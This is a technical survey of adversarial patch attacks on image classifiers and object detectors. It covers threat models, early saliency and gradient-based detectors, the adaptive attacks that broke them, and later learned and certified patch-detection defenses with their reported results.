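# Detecting adversarial patches: from saliency methods to certified detection

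## What is an adversarial patch, and what counts as detecting one?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make a computer vision model make a mistake. Outside the laboratory, it is usually a sticker or a printed sheet. Somebody puts it on a road sign or a tabletop, a camera photographs the scene, and the model gets the whole image wrong. Patch detection means noticing the attack before anything acts on the wrong answer.

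Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a grid of pixels and return one label from a fixed list, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, such as ImageNet. They do very well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can compute how a network's output responds to each pixel can construct inputs, called adversarial examples, on which it fails. Until 2017, most work on them concerned changes spread over the entire image and too faint for a person to see.

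A patch is a cruder but more practical attack. It also seems to give the defender an advantage, because it leaves most of the image unchanged. Nearly every defense against patches depends on how useful that advantage is.

### The first attacks

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be invisible. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

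To make the sticker, they adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the probability of "toaster". At each step they pasted the current version onto training photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations. The finished patch therefore works on average over many scenes, and the attacker does not need to know in advance what the camera will see. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in the same way, did far worse. However, a patch this general has to be large. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that these patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, and about 35% when disguised as something innocuous.

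Karmon and his coauthors studied how small a patch could be if it never touched the main object. They put squares of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the area, near the corners of images of 299 by 299 pixels. When they computed the patch for one image and one position, the network's label changed in 98% of trials. That figure overstates the attack's practical strength, because the pixel values could go beyond what a real image can contain, and shifting such a patch by a single pixel made it fail. With legitimate pixel values, and patches trained to work across images and positions, the label changed 78.9% of the time. All these tests were digital, with no printing or cameras. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a later defense, notes that both teams had access to the internals of the networks they attacked.

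A few months before the toaster sticker, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45" (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). The classifier did so from all 15 combinations of distance and angle in their stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a video shot while driving toward the sign. This is probably the most famous result in the area, but the team attacked classifiers they had built themselves and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly, the rate of "Speed Limit 45" readings fell to 70% on average. They also used several separate stickers, whereas most later defenses assume a single square.

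Production cars have turned out to be harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks, including the stop-sign method, on four commercial vehicle models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, though an attack worked every time against certain functions. The rate was low partly because these cars store a sign once they have detected it and keep it until they have driven past, so a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach. The researchers also had no access to the cars' models and designed their stickers using public substitutes, so the low rate applies to attackers without that access. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches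 Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) has since reported high success rates for printed patches in real scenes.

### The threat model

A defense only means something relative to a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The notation here follows Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. Let x be a clean image, y₀ its true label, and f(x) the label that the classifier returns. A patch region P is a grid the size of the image, with ones inside a square and zeros everywhere else. The attacker chooses P from the allowed regions, which normally means a square of a given size at any position, and fills it with any pixel values z. The result is

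x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies the grids pixel by pixel. The left-hand term keeps everything outside the square as it was, and the right-hand term puts the attacker's content inside. A(x) is the set of all images that the attacker can produce from x in this way. A member x′ of A(x) is harmful if f(x′) ≠ y₀.

The usual, pessimistic assumption is that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption, as does most work on provable defenses. Even with the restriction to squares, a guarantee can cover other shapes. As Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, a guarantee against all squares of a given size also covers any shape that fits inside one, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

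In the older kind of attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε (‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε). A patch attack limits where pixels can change but not by how much.

Replacing a faint change to the whole image with a visible change to a small area makes the attack feasible with paper and glue. Eykholt and colleagues list the obstacles that a faint whole-image change meets in the physical world. The attacker would have to control a road sign's background, which changes as the car moves. A camera may not register such small differences, and a printer does not reproduce colors exactly, so printing errors can swamp the pattern. A sticker sits entirely on an object the attacker can reach, and its contrasts are strong enough to survive a cheap printer and a mediocre camera. People can see the sticker, but Brown and colleagues observe that many models run with nobody checking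 each input, and that a passer-by who notices it may take it for art.

Papers on adversarial patches give patch sizes in pixels or as a percentage of the image. The most common setting is a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, which covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. Such a patch fits at 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and at each position the attacker sets 3,072 color values with 256 options each. This makes A(x) too large to check member by member. A defender who wants a guarantee still has to deal with every member, while the attacker needs to find only one that is harmful.

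McCoyd and colleagues measured how a patch's size affects its success on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. For each of 100 images, they picked a target label from among those the classifier considered least likely, then tried to produce that label with a patch at every possible position. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels (2% of the image) succeeded on 19% of the images, 6 by 6 (4.6%) on 45%, and 8 by 8 (8.2%) on 80%. When a 6 by 6 patch could fool the classifier on a digit, it could usually do so from many positions, 41 on average. On Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing, 4 by 4 patches succeeded on 27% of the images and 6 by 6 patches on 60%.

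These rates probably understate the danger, because the threat model counts any wrong label as harmful, while the experiment counted only one difficult target. Percentages of image area are also hard to compare between datasets. At 2% of the area, the LaVAN patches changed the label on most ImageNet photographs, while the MNIST patches produced the target label on fewer than one in five digits. The attacks had different targets, but the attacker also had 1,764 color pixels to work with in a photograph and only 16 gray ones in a digit. "2%" is therefore safer to read as the size limit under which someone tested or proved a defense than as a measure of how much harm a patch can do.

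### What counts as detection

A detector adds a warning function w to the classifier. For each image, w(x) is either true, in which case the system raises an alert, or false. The possible outcomes are these:

| | Correct label, no alert | Alert | Wrong label, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched image | The attack has failed | The attack has lost its surprise, and a fallback takes over | Silent error: the attacker wins |
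| Clean image | Normal operation | False alert, if the label was correct | Ordinary mistake |

Zhou and colleagues define the attacker's goal as finding an x′ in A(x) that the classifier mislabels, f(x′) ≠ y₀, without raising an alert, so that w(x′) is false. The detector therefore has to ensure that no patched image gets a wrong label without an alert. It does not have to find every sticker or say where it is. If the classifier still reads a stop sign correctly, the sticker has done no harm and there is no need to flag it. If the classifier misreads the sign but the detector raises an alert, any system that uses the label is warned not to trust it. McCoyd and colleagues describe a working detector as putting the attacker in a bind, because a patch achieves nothing unless it changes the classifier's answer, and changing the answer raises an alert.

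"Harmful" is also defined relative to the true label, not the label the classifier returned before the attack. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that the classifier misreads, with no patch involved, as a sign lifting the speed limit. If the detector flags this clean image, an attacker could use a patch to suppress the alert while leaving the wrong label in place. A detector that only looked for changes of label would miss this attack.

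The bottom row of the table matters because a detector that raises an alert on every image never lets a silent error through, but is useless. Any claim about detection therefore needs to include the false alert ratio, which is the share of correctly labelled clean images on which the detector raises an alert. The table also leaves out attackers who only want to cause disruption, such as making cars brake or clogging checkpoints. An alert may be enough for them, but under the standard definitions their attack has failed.

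The usefulness of an alert depends on the fallback. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a checkpoint with automatic face or baggage recognition, where staff could inspect the flagged cases closely and let more of the others through. A car can hand control to the driver or to a simpler safety mechanism. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated such interventions in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* and found that timely action by drivers and by automated mechanisms matters for preventing accidents, although the interventions can conflict.

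To be timely, an alert has to come before the attack takes effect. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) studied patches on the road surface that steer a lane-centering system off course. It used 2.5 seconds as the average driver reaction time, during which a car at 60 miles an hour covers about 67 meters. Even a fully attentive driver who responded as soon as the car began to drift would be too late. That is a reason to check the image itself rather than wait for the car to behave oddly.

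### Testing a defense and proving one

Suppose a defender builds a detector, runs the known patch attacks against it, and catches nearly all of them. The detector is an empirical defense, because the evidence for it consists of the attacks that people have tried. But those attacks target the undefended model. The attacker didn't optimize the patches to evade the detector, so catching them is only weak evidence that the detector would catch a patch designed to evade it.

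*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense has been completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker can adapt the attack to the new version.

Chiang and colleagues tested a defense that dampens the parts of an image where neighboring pixels differ sharply. When attackers computed 42 by 42 pixel patches without accounting for the dampening, the classifier kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet. When they accounted for it, accuracy fell to 14%, even though they placed patches only in the corners.

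Defenders can miss weaknesses even when they attack their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, although the defenders had attempted adaptive evaluations in every case. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and each attack had to be tuned to the particular defense, so defenders cannot rely on one standard test.

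A defense should be judged by the share of images for which A(x) contains no option that lets the attacker succeed. Running an attack means searching A(x), and the search can miss an option that would succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true share, and a better attack can lower it.

A certificate bounds the same figure from below. It is a proof about one clean image x that covers every member of A(x), including patches that nobody has thought of yet. Certified detection guarantees that every harmful x′ in A(x) triggers an alert. Certified recovery gives the stronger guarantee that the system returns the correct label for every x′ in A(x). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system both labels correctly and certifies. An image that the system cannot certify may still be safe in practice.

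Certificates, though, hold only for patches up to the stated size. They also normally start from a clean image, but in deployment there is no way to know whether an image is clean. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to issue certificates for inputs that may already contain a patch, but their proof still assumes that the input is either a clean image or a clean image with one square patch of bounded size.

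## Why did detectors based on saliency and image gradients fail?

The first defenses against patches came without proofs. Their designers searched the patches from published attacks for traits that ordinary photographs lack, and found two. The patch influenced the classifier's output far more than such a small area normally does, and its pattern was noisy, with sharp jumps from one pixel to the next.

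Researchers use "large gradients" to describe two different traits of adversarial patches. The model gradient is how much the classifier's output changes when a pixel changes slightly, so it depends on the network. The image gradient is how much the color changes between neighboring pixels, and computing it requires only the picture. Of the two best-known early defenses, Digital Watermarking uses the model gradient and Local Gradient Smoothing uses the image gradient.

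### Digital Watermarking

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated a patch like a watermark stamped on a photograph and tried to find and remove it. The defense first computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output for the label it has just returned. It selects the pixels whose influence exceeds a threshold, fills small holes in the areas they form, and discards any area below a minimum size. It then blacks out the remaining areas and runs the classifier again. The idea is that influential pixels are thinly spread in a natural image but form a dense cluster on a patch.

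Hayes tested this defense on 400 ImageNet images with the classifier VGG-19. When patches covered 2% of the image and the attacker was aiming for a particular label, the defense neutralized about 95% of the successful attacks. When the attacker stopped as soon as the label changed, it neutralized only 63%. These weaker attacks left a fainter trace in the saliency map, so the defense worked best against patches stronger than needed to change the label.

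It also reduced VGG-19's clean accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) later tested the defense on 50,000 images with another network, Inception v3, and found that it lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 52.8%. The defended network did better on images with a small patch (67.7%) than on clean ones. On a clean image, the saliency map tends to highlight the object itself, which the defense then blacks out.

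Hayes also attacked his own defense. The usual optimization stalled against the defended classifier, because the defense blacked out the pattern as soon as it became influential enough, which left the attacker with no information on how to improve it. Hayes got around this by scattering the altered pixels so they no longer formed a dense cluster. With 2% of the pixels altered in one block, the defense neutralized 98.0% of successful attacks. This fell to 91.2% when he scattered the same number of pixels over 5% of the image, 29.9% over a quarter of it, and 4.6% over the whole image. But pixels scattered over a whole image are no longer a patch, and Hayes concluded that the defense would hold against an attacker confined to a small region.

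### Local Gradient Smoothing

Naseer and his coauthors built their defense on the noisy texture. For each pixel of an image x, they computed the size of the image gradient in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b,

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²),

and rescaled it so that the smallest value in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. Call the result g(x). They then divided the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and set g(x) to zero in every block where its average was 0.1 or less, so that the defense leaves calm areas alone. The classifier receives

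T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg(x)),

where λ sets the strength of the smoothing and λg(x) cannot exceed 1. At the strongest setting they tested, λ = 2.3, any pixel in a busy block with g(x) above about 0.43 turns black.

The smoothing appeared to work well. Patches of 42 by 42 pixels reduced the accuracy of the undefended Inception v3 to 11.0%. With smoothing, accuracy under the same attack was 70.9%, almost the same as the defended network's 71.1% on clean images. For patches of 60 by 60 pixels, smoothing raised accuracy from 0.8% to 69.4%.

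Naseer and his coauthors also ran an adaptive attack, using a method called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had introduced. It deals with a practical problem for attackers. To optimize a patch against a defended classifier f(T(x)), the attacker needs to know how the output responds to each pixel of x, and therefore has to differentiate T as well as f. If T contains a hard threshold, most small changes to a pixel have no effect on which side of the threshold it falls, so the derivative is zero or undefined and the optimization has nothing to follow. BPDA runs the real defense in the forward direction, but substitutes something smoother when computing derivatives. The simplest substitute is the identity, which means acting as if T(x) = x:

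∇ₓ f(T(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = T(x).

This attack succeeded on 88% of 1,000 images without a defense and on 18% with the smoothing. Naseer and colleagues argued that their method suppressed the noise so strongly that little remained for BPDA to use.

### How both defenses broke

Local Gradient Smoothing is the dampening defense that Chiang and colleagues broke, as described earlier. They attacked Digital Watermarking in the same way and also tried larger patches. With the same networks as in the original tests, attacks that ignored the defenses mostly reproduced the published results, but attacks that accounted for them did not:

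| Defense | Attack | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Accounts for it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | Ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | Accounts for it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attack on Digital Watermarking used BPDA, with the identity function replacing the defense in the gradient computation. This suits the problem Hayes had described, in which changing a pixel that the defense blacks out has no effect, so its true derivative is zero. The identity still gives the attacker a direction for changing the pixel, so the optimization can continue.

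Chiang and his coauthors attacked Local Gradient Smoothing by differentiating directly through the formula for T, which is mostly multiplication, so they didn't need to pretend that the defense did nothing. The block and threshold steps have no useful derivative, but the rest of the formula supplied enough information for the attack to work. Naseer and his coauthors had not used this information in their test. They had also required the attacker to produce one particular wrong label, whereas Chiang and his coauthors counted any wrong label as a success, so some of the gap between the two results comes from the easier goal.

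These defenses repair images rather than raise alerts, and the table shows how often the repair failed. A system could instead raise an alert whenever the repair changed the label. To avoid an alert, the attacker would then need the image to get the same wrong label before and after the repair. Chiang and his coauthors didn't test that version, but their attack shows that neither defense could be relied on to find and neutralize a patch.

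### Why the clues disappeared

The published attacks had optimized their patches for one thing, which was a wrong label. Nothing in that objective penalized noisy pixels or a dense cluster in the saliency map. Those traits were by-products of the search, and patches without them can also fool the classifier. If D(x′) measures how suspicious a patched image x′ looks to the defender, an attacker who knows D can minimize

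L(x′) + c·D(x′),

where L is small when the classifier is wrong and c sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Attacking through a repair step has the same effect without an explicit second term, since only patterns that survive the repair can lower L.

An attacker can evade such a detector only if a patch can fool the classifier without producing the clue the detector looks for, and ordinary networks seem to offer many ways to do that. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) studied ResNet-50, a standard classifier that combines evidence from many positions in the image. The evidence at each position depends on a region of up to 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the usual 224 by 224 input, so even a small patch falls within most of these regions. On ImageNet, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of positions that favored a wrong label from 59.9% to 84.4%,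 and the network's final answer was wrong 99.9% of the time. The patches also produced some extremely large values, which a defender might look for, but an attacker who can influence so many positions probably doesn't need extreme values at any of them.

### SentiNet's pasting test

A better clue would be something that the attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) proposed one for universal patches, which work in any scene, like the toaster sticker. If such a patch controls the model's prediction, the defender can cut it out, paste it onto other images and check whether it controls the predictions for those too.

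SentiNet first finds the region to cut out using Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse saliency map from the later layers of a network. SentiNet keeps everything above 15% of the map's maximum. Because this region may include part of the real object, SentiNet also computes maps for other labels that the classifier assigns to segments of the image, and subtracts them to get further candidate regions.

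SentiNet then pastes each candidate region onto about 100 clean images and counts how many receive the suspicious label. A large region could change labels just by covering the object underneath, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents and records the classifier's average confidence. A patch should give many images the suspicious label, while noise of the same shape should leave the classifier fairly confident. SentiNet learns from clean images which combinations of count and confidence are normal and flags outliers, so it needs no examples of attacks.

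In the main test, a toaster patch covering about 25% of the image fooled VGG-16 on 338 of 400 images. SentiNet caught 333 of them and flagged about 5% of clean images. In a video test, it caught 93.7% of the frames with a printed patch next to a banana and flagged 9.8% of the frames without a patch. The whole process took about 2.5 seconds per image, which the SentiNet paper acknowledges could be impractical for driving.

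The SentiNet researchers also attacked their own detector. A patch in one corner could not move the Grad-CAM highlight to another corner, but it could shrink the highlight, and the pasting test is useless if SentiNet cuts out the wrong region. So they optimized patches to both fool the classifier and shrink the highlight, trying different weights for the two goals. For each weighting, they tested 40 patches on 100 images each. At the best setting, the patches achieved both goals only about 10% of the time, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the goals conflict. However, partly transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image could evade detection with 90% attack success, though patches that large are much less practical.

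An attacker could try to evade SentiNet more simply by designing a patch for only one image. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch may pose a problem for SentiNet, because it need not work when pasted onto other images. The threat model for most later defenses allows these patches.

SentiNet was also meant to protect networks that an attacker had tampered with before deployment. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) later trained a network to produce both a chosen label and a misleading saliency map whenever a small trigger appeared. The training objective had one term for the label and another for the difference between the actual map and the map the attacker wanted. In one version, every triggered image received the attacker's label while Grad-CAM showed a meaningless fixed pattern, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92%.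 Another version, which the paper used against SentiNet, kept the map that the original network would have produced. This attacker has to change the network's weights, so the result doesn't show that a sticker could do the same to an intact network.

### Themis, SpaNN and the choice of threshold

All these defenses depend on thresholds, and an attacker who knows a threshold can design a patch that stays just below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) illustrates this with Themis, a detector from 2023. Themis marks the activations in a network's first layer that exceed a fixed fraction of the maximum. When a window contains enough marked activations, Themis covers the corresponding part of the image and raises an alert if the classifier's output changes. It assumes there is at most one patch.

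SpaNN also uses activations from an early layer, but applies 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the maximum in steps of 5%. At each threshold, it groups neighboring marked activations into clusters and records the number of marked activations, the number of clusters, the clusters' average spread, and how much that spread varies. Each of these four measurements forms a curve as the threshold rises. A small neural network, trained on clean images and images with one patch, turns the curves into a score between 0 and 1. An attacker has to make all four curves look normal instead of getting past a single cutoff.

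SpaNN did well against non-adaptive attacks. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each detector correctly classified as clean or attacked, counting only attacks that changed the predicted label. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Patches per image | SpaNN | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Two | 96.6% | 63.9% |
| Four | 97.3% | 57.8% |

Themis was slightly better on the case it was built for and nearly useless on the others. SpaNN was less accurate when the patches hid people or other objects from an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the things it finds. With one patch per object, it classified 90.2% of images correctly on one dataset and 86.1% on another.

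For the adaptive test, the attacker tried to hide people from an object detector and from SpaNN at once, by minimizing

(1 − γ)·L(p) + γ·S(p),

where L(p) is low when patch p hides its target, S(p) is the average SpaNN score, and γ is the weight on stealth. The team trained five patches at each of seven values of γ, from 0 to 0.95. Patches that were better at avoiding SpaNN were worse at hiding people, and their effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. Byrd Victorica and colleagues conclude that SpaNN is robust to adaptive attackers.

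The same patches also evaded other detectors, although they had not been optimized against them. Jedi, which looks for areas of unusually high entropy in the image, and Themis both had detection rates well below those their designers had reported under adaptive attack. NAPGuard, a network trained to recognize patches, was unaffected at most settings but missed many more patches at γ = 0.95. These detectors measure different things but may all respond to the same concentrated, busy pattern. If so, an attacker who removes that pattern to evade one detector also removes much of what the others respond to, and it would be risky to combine several such detectors and treat them as independent checks.

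### What hiding costs the attacker

Attacks seem to lose almost none of their strength when they are adapted to evade Local Gradient Smoothing. In the tests by Naseer and his coauthors, the undefended network kept 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% accuracy against the three patch sizes. Against the adaptive attack of Chiang and his coauthors, the defended network kept 14%, 5% and 3%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different attacks, but the defense had earlier restored nearly all the lost accuracy, and against the adaptive attack it restored only a few percentage points.

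Evading SentiNet and SpaNN appears to reduce an attack's success rate more than evading the defenses tested in Chiang et al. This is probably partly because the attacks on SentiNet and SpaNN needed patches that worked on many images. The attacks in Chiang et al. fit each patch to a single known image, which leaves more freedom to evade a defense while also fooling the classifier. An attacker who prints a sticker for use in changing scenes has less of that freedom, so SentiNet and SpaNN may be more useful against physical attacks than digital ones. Even then, a low average success rate offers limited protection, because an attacker can generate many patches in private and use the best.

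The tests also probably overstate how hard SentiNet and SpaNN are to evade, because the detectors' own designers ran the adaptive attacks. SpaNN's thresholding and clustering steps give an attacker no useful derivatives, so the test result depends heavily on how well the attack works around them. Local Gradient Smoothing had also looked hard to evade when only its designers had tried.

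## Can a network learn to find and remove patches?

The defenses in the last section used hand-written rules to find patches. Other researchers have trained networks to find them instead. Training examples are easy to make, because anyone who pastes a patch onto a photograph knows exactly which pixels it covers.

Most of these defenses mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, blank or repaint them, and run the original model on the cleaned image. The model needs no retraining. The main aim is to restore the right answer, but a system can also raise an alert whenever the repair changes the label, as Byrd Victorica and colleagues did with Jedi.

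Removing a patch works well if the defender knows where it is. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) blanked out the exact location of patches that covered 2% of each ImageNet photograph. The classifier was then right 81.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% on clean images. With patches covering 9% of each aerial image, accuracy fell from 92.9% on clean images to 87.8%, probably because a larger patch hides more of the scene. Most of the difficulty is therefore finding a patch that the attacker has designed to escape notice.

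### Segment and Complete

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) presents SAC, a defense for object detectors. The usual score for detectors is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses objects or draws boxes where there is no object. A box generally counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Mean AP is the average over all types of object.

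SAC starts with a segmenter, a network that gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. Liu and colleagues generated 55,000 images by attacking an object detector with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They trained the segmenter to minimize

L(M̂, M) = −Σ [M log M̂ + (1 − M) log(1 − M̂)],

where M is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, M̂ is the predicted probability, and the sum runs over all pixels. The loss is large when the segmenter is confidently wrong.

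This teaches the segmenter what ordinary patches look like, but an attacker who knows about the segmenter can design a patch that it will miss. The team therefore continued training on such patches. For each image, they searched for the patch content that maximized L, then adjusted the segmenter to reduce L on that patch. This stage doesn't use the object detector, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors.

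The segmenter marks every pixel with a probability above 0.5. Because an attacker may still get it to overlook parts of a patch, SAC adds a step called shape completion, which fills in the gaps on the assumption that the patch is a square. Suppose the square's side is s pixels. SAC compares the segmenter's mask with every s by s square in the image and counts the pixels on which the two disagree, which is called the Hamming distance. If the segmenter has marked N pixels in the whole image and n of them lie inside the square, the distance is

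d = s² + N − 2n.

SAC blanks every square for which d ≤ γs², where γ is a tolerance. So if the segmenter's mask is within that distance of the true patch, SAC is guaranteed to blank the whole patch. For example, if the segmenter marks 8,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a patch and nothing else, then d = 2,000, or 0.2 of the patch's area. With γ = 0.37, SAC blanks the whole patch, plus a margin from neighboring squares that also meet the condition.

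The guarantee holds only when its condition is met, and nothing limits the segmenter's error on a patch designed to fool it, so the guarantee is not a certificate. SAC also isn't given the patch's size, so it tries several, starting with γ = 0.1 and raising γ only until some square qualifies. If an attacker gets the segmenter to mark only a 25 by 25 square inside a 100 by 100 patch, the marked area matches a candidate square exactly. SAC would blank that square and stop, leaving more than 90% of the patch in place.

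SAC nevertheless did well in its designers' tests. On 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, mean AP was 49.0 with no attack. The table shows the results when an attacker who knew the defense optimized a 100 by 100 patch.

| Defense | Mean AP under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| Segmenter with ordinary training | 18.7 |
| Segmenter also trained on patches designed to evade it | 40.5 |
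| Full SAC, with shape completion | 44.0 |

Most of the gain came from training the segmenter against attacks on itself. An attack that ignored SAC left mean AP at 45.0, and the adaptive attack was barely more effective. Liu and colleagues tried several ways to attack through the steps that have no useful derivative, and the more elaborate ones generally did worse than the simplest. This could mean that SAC is robust or that the optimization had trouble finding effective attacks.

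SAC also reduced the attack success rate on photographs of printed patches, from 7.97% to 2.17%. On the set of 138 photographs, that is a drop from 11 successes to 3, so the attack rarely succeeded even without SAC.

### PatchZero

Xu and colleagues defended image classifiers in a similar way with PatchZero. A network marks the suspicious pixels, then the defense widens the marked area slightly and fills it with the dataset's average color. The defense makes no assumption about the patch's size or shape.

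Xu and colleagues attacked PatchZero with BPDA, the method from the last section that substitutes a smoother function when computing derivatives. They replaced the threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest near the threshold, so the attack concentrates on the pixels whose marking it can most easily change. The SAC team had used the identity function instead. Xu and colleagues believed their attack was stronger than the one used on SAC, although they couldn't compare the two defenses directly.

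The network learned in two stages. It first trained on patches optimized only against the classifier, because an untrained patch finder gives the attacker misleading gradients. Once it could find most of those, it trained on patches optimized against the whole pipeline, with new ones generated at every step.

Patches covering 2% of the image reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 14.4%. With PatchZero, accuracy was 75.6% when the attack did not account for the defense and 55.5% when it did. This 20-point drop is much larger than SAC's, but it doesn't show that PatchZero is the weaker defense, because its designers may have attacked it more effectively.

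### Looking for properties that all patches share

A trained segmenter may fail on patches that look unlike its training examples. Several other defenses instead look for a property that effective patches are supposed to share.

Jedi locates patches by their high local entropy. Local entropy measures how varied the pixels are within a small window. If p(v) is the share of pixels in the window with value v, the entropy is −Σ p(v) log p(v), so a busy pattern scores higher than a clear sky. Jedi selects the windows that score above a threshold derived from clean images, uses a small network to fill out the region they form, and paints over it. Zmask detects over-activation, meaning unusually large internal values in the model, and masks the part of the image that causes them.

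A patch usually has little relation to its surroundings, and PAD uses this to find it. PAD looks for regions that share little information with neighboring regions (low mutual information) and that respond differently to image compression. It then uses SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation network, to outline the patch.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Because the model has learned what ordinary images look like, DIFFender can use it to find a region that doesn't fit and repaint that region with something more plausible.

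### How the defenses compare

Results for these defenses are hard to compare because they come from tests on different attacks and datasets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine empirical defenses and two certified ones under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors to produce 94 patches, each of them universal, like the toaster sticker. They then pasted each patch onto test images from COCO and INRIA-Person, a collection of photographs of people, which gave 94,000 images.

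The table shows the AP for detecting people despite patches designed to hide them. Besides the defenses already described, it includes Ad-YOLO, which trains an object detector to recognize patches as another type of object, and NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions unlike those in clean images.

| Defense | Average AP | AP in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
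| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

Local Gradient Smoothing came fourth, even though Chiang and colleagues had broken it five years earlier. The attackers in this part of the study knew the object detectors but did not try to evade the defenses, so the ranking is little evidence of how well the defenses would work against a competent attacker.

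The comparison also shows that a defense can do nearly as well without locating the patch precisely. Against one attack, T-SEA, NAPGuard's masks scored 77% for overlap with the true patches and PAD's scored only 24%, yet AP was 79.2 with NAPGuard and 73.6 with PAD. A crude mask can cover enough of the patch to stop the attack, but it may also cover the people. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches, many of the other defenses did better than PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for anything that has to react quickly.

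### Natural-looking and unseen patches

Some attackers use image generators to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as one of a dog. SAC did almost nothing against two such attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, changing AP by −0.01 and +0.2, while PAD raised it by 9.7 and 13.4. However, these patches are also much weaker, apparently because they have to look natural. AP without any defense was 73.5 and 71.2, compared with between 34 and 44 for three conventional attacks.

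Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency between natural-looking and conventional patches, although earlier researchers had suggested that natural-looking patches evade defenses because they lack fine, high-frequency detail. Conventional patches were, however, statistically similar to one another, and natural-looking patches were less similar to them. A network trained mostly on conventional patches would therefore have trouble recognizing natural-looking ones.

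If so, more varied training data should help, and it did. After retraining on the new dataset, SAC's AP against an attack called AdvCloak rose from 4.2 to 71.3, although the retraining data contained no AdvCloak patches. Ad-YOLO improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 on the same attack, so the benefit varies a lot between defenses. However, nobody had optimized the AdvCloak patches to evade the retrained networks.

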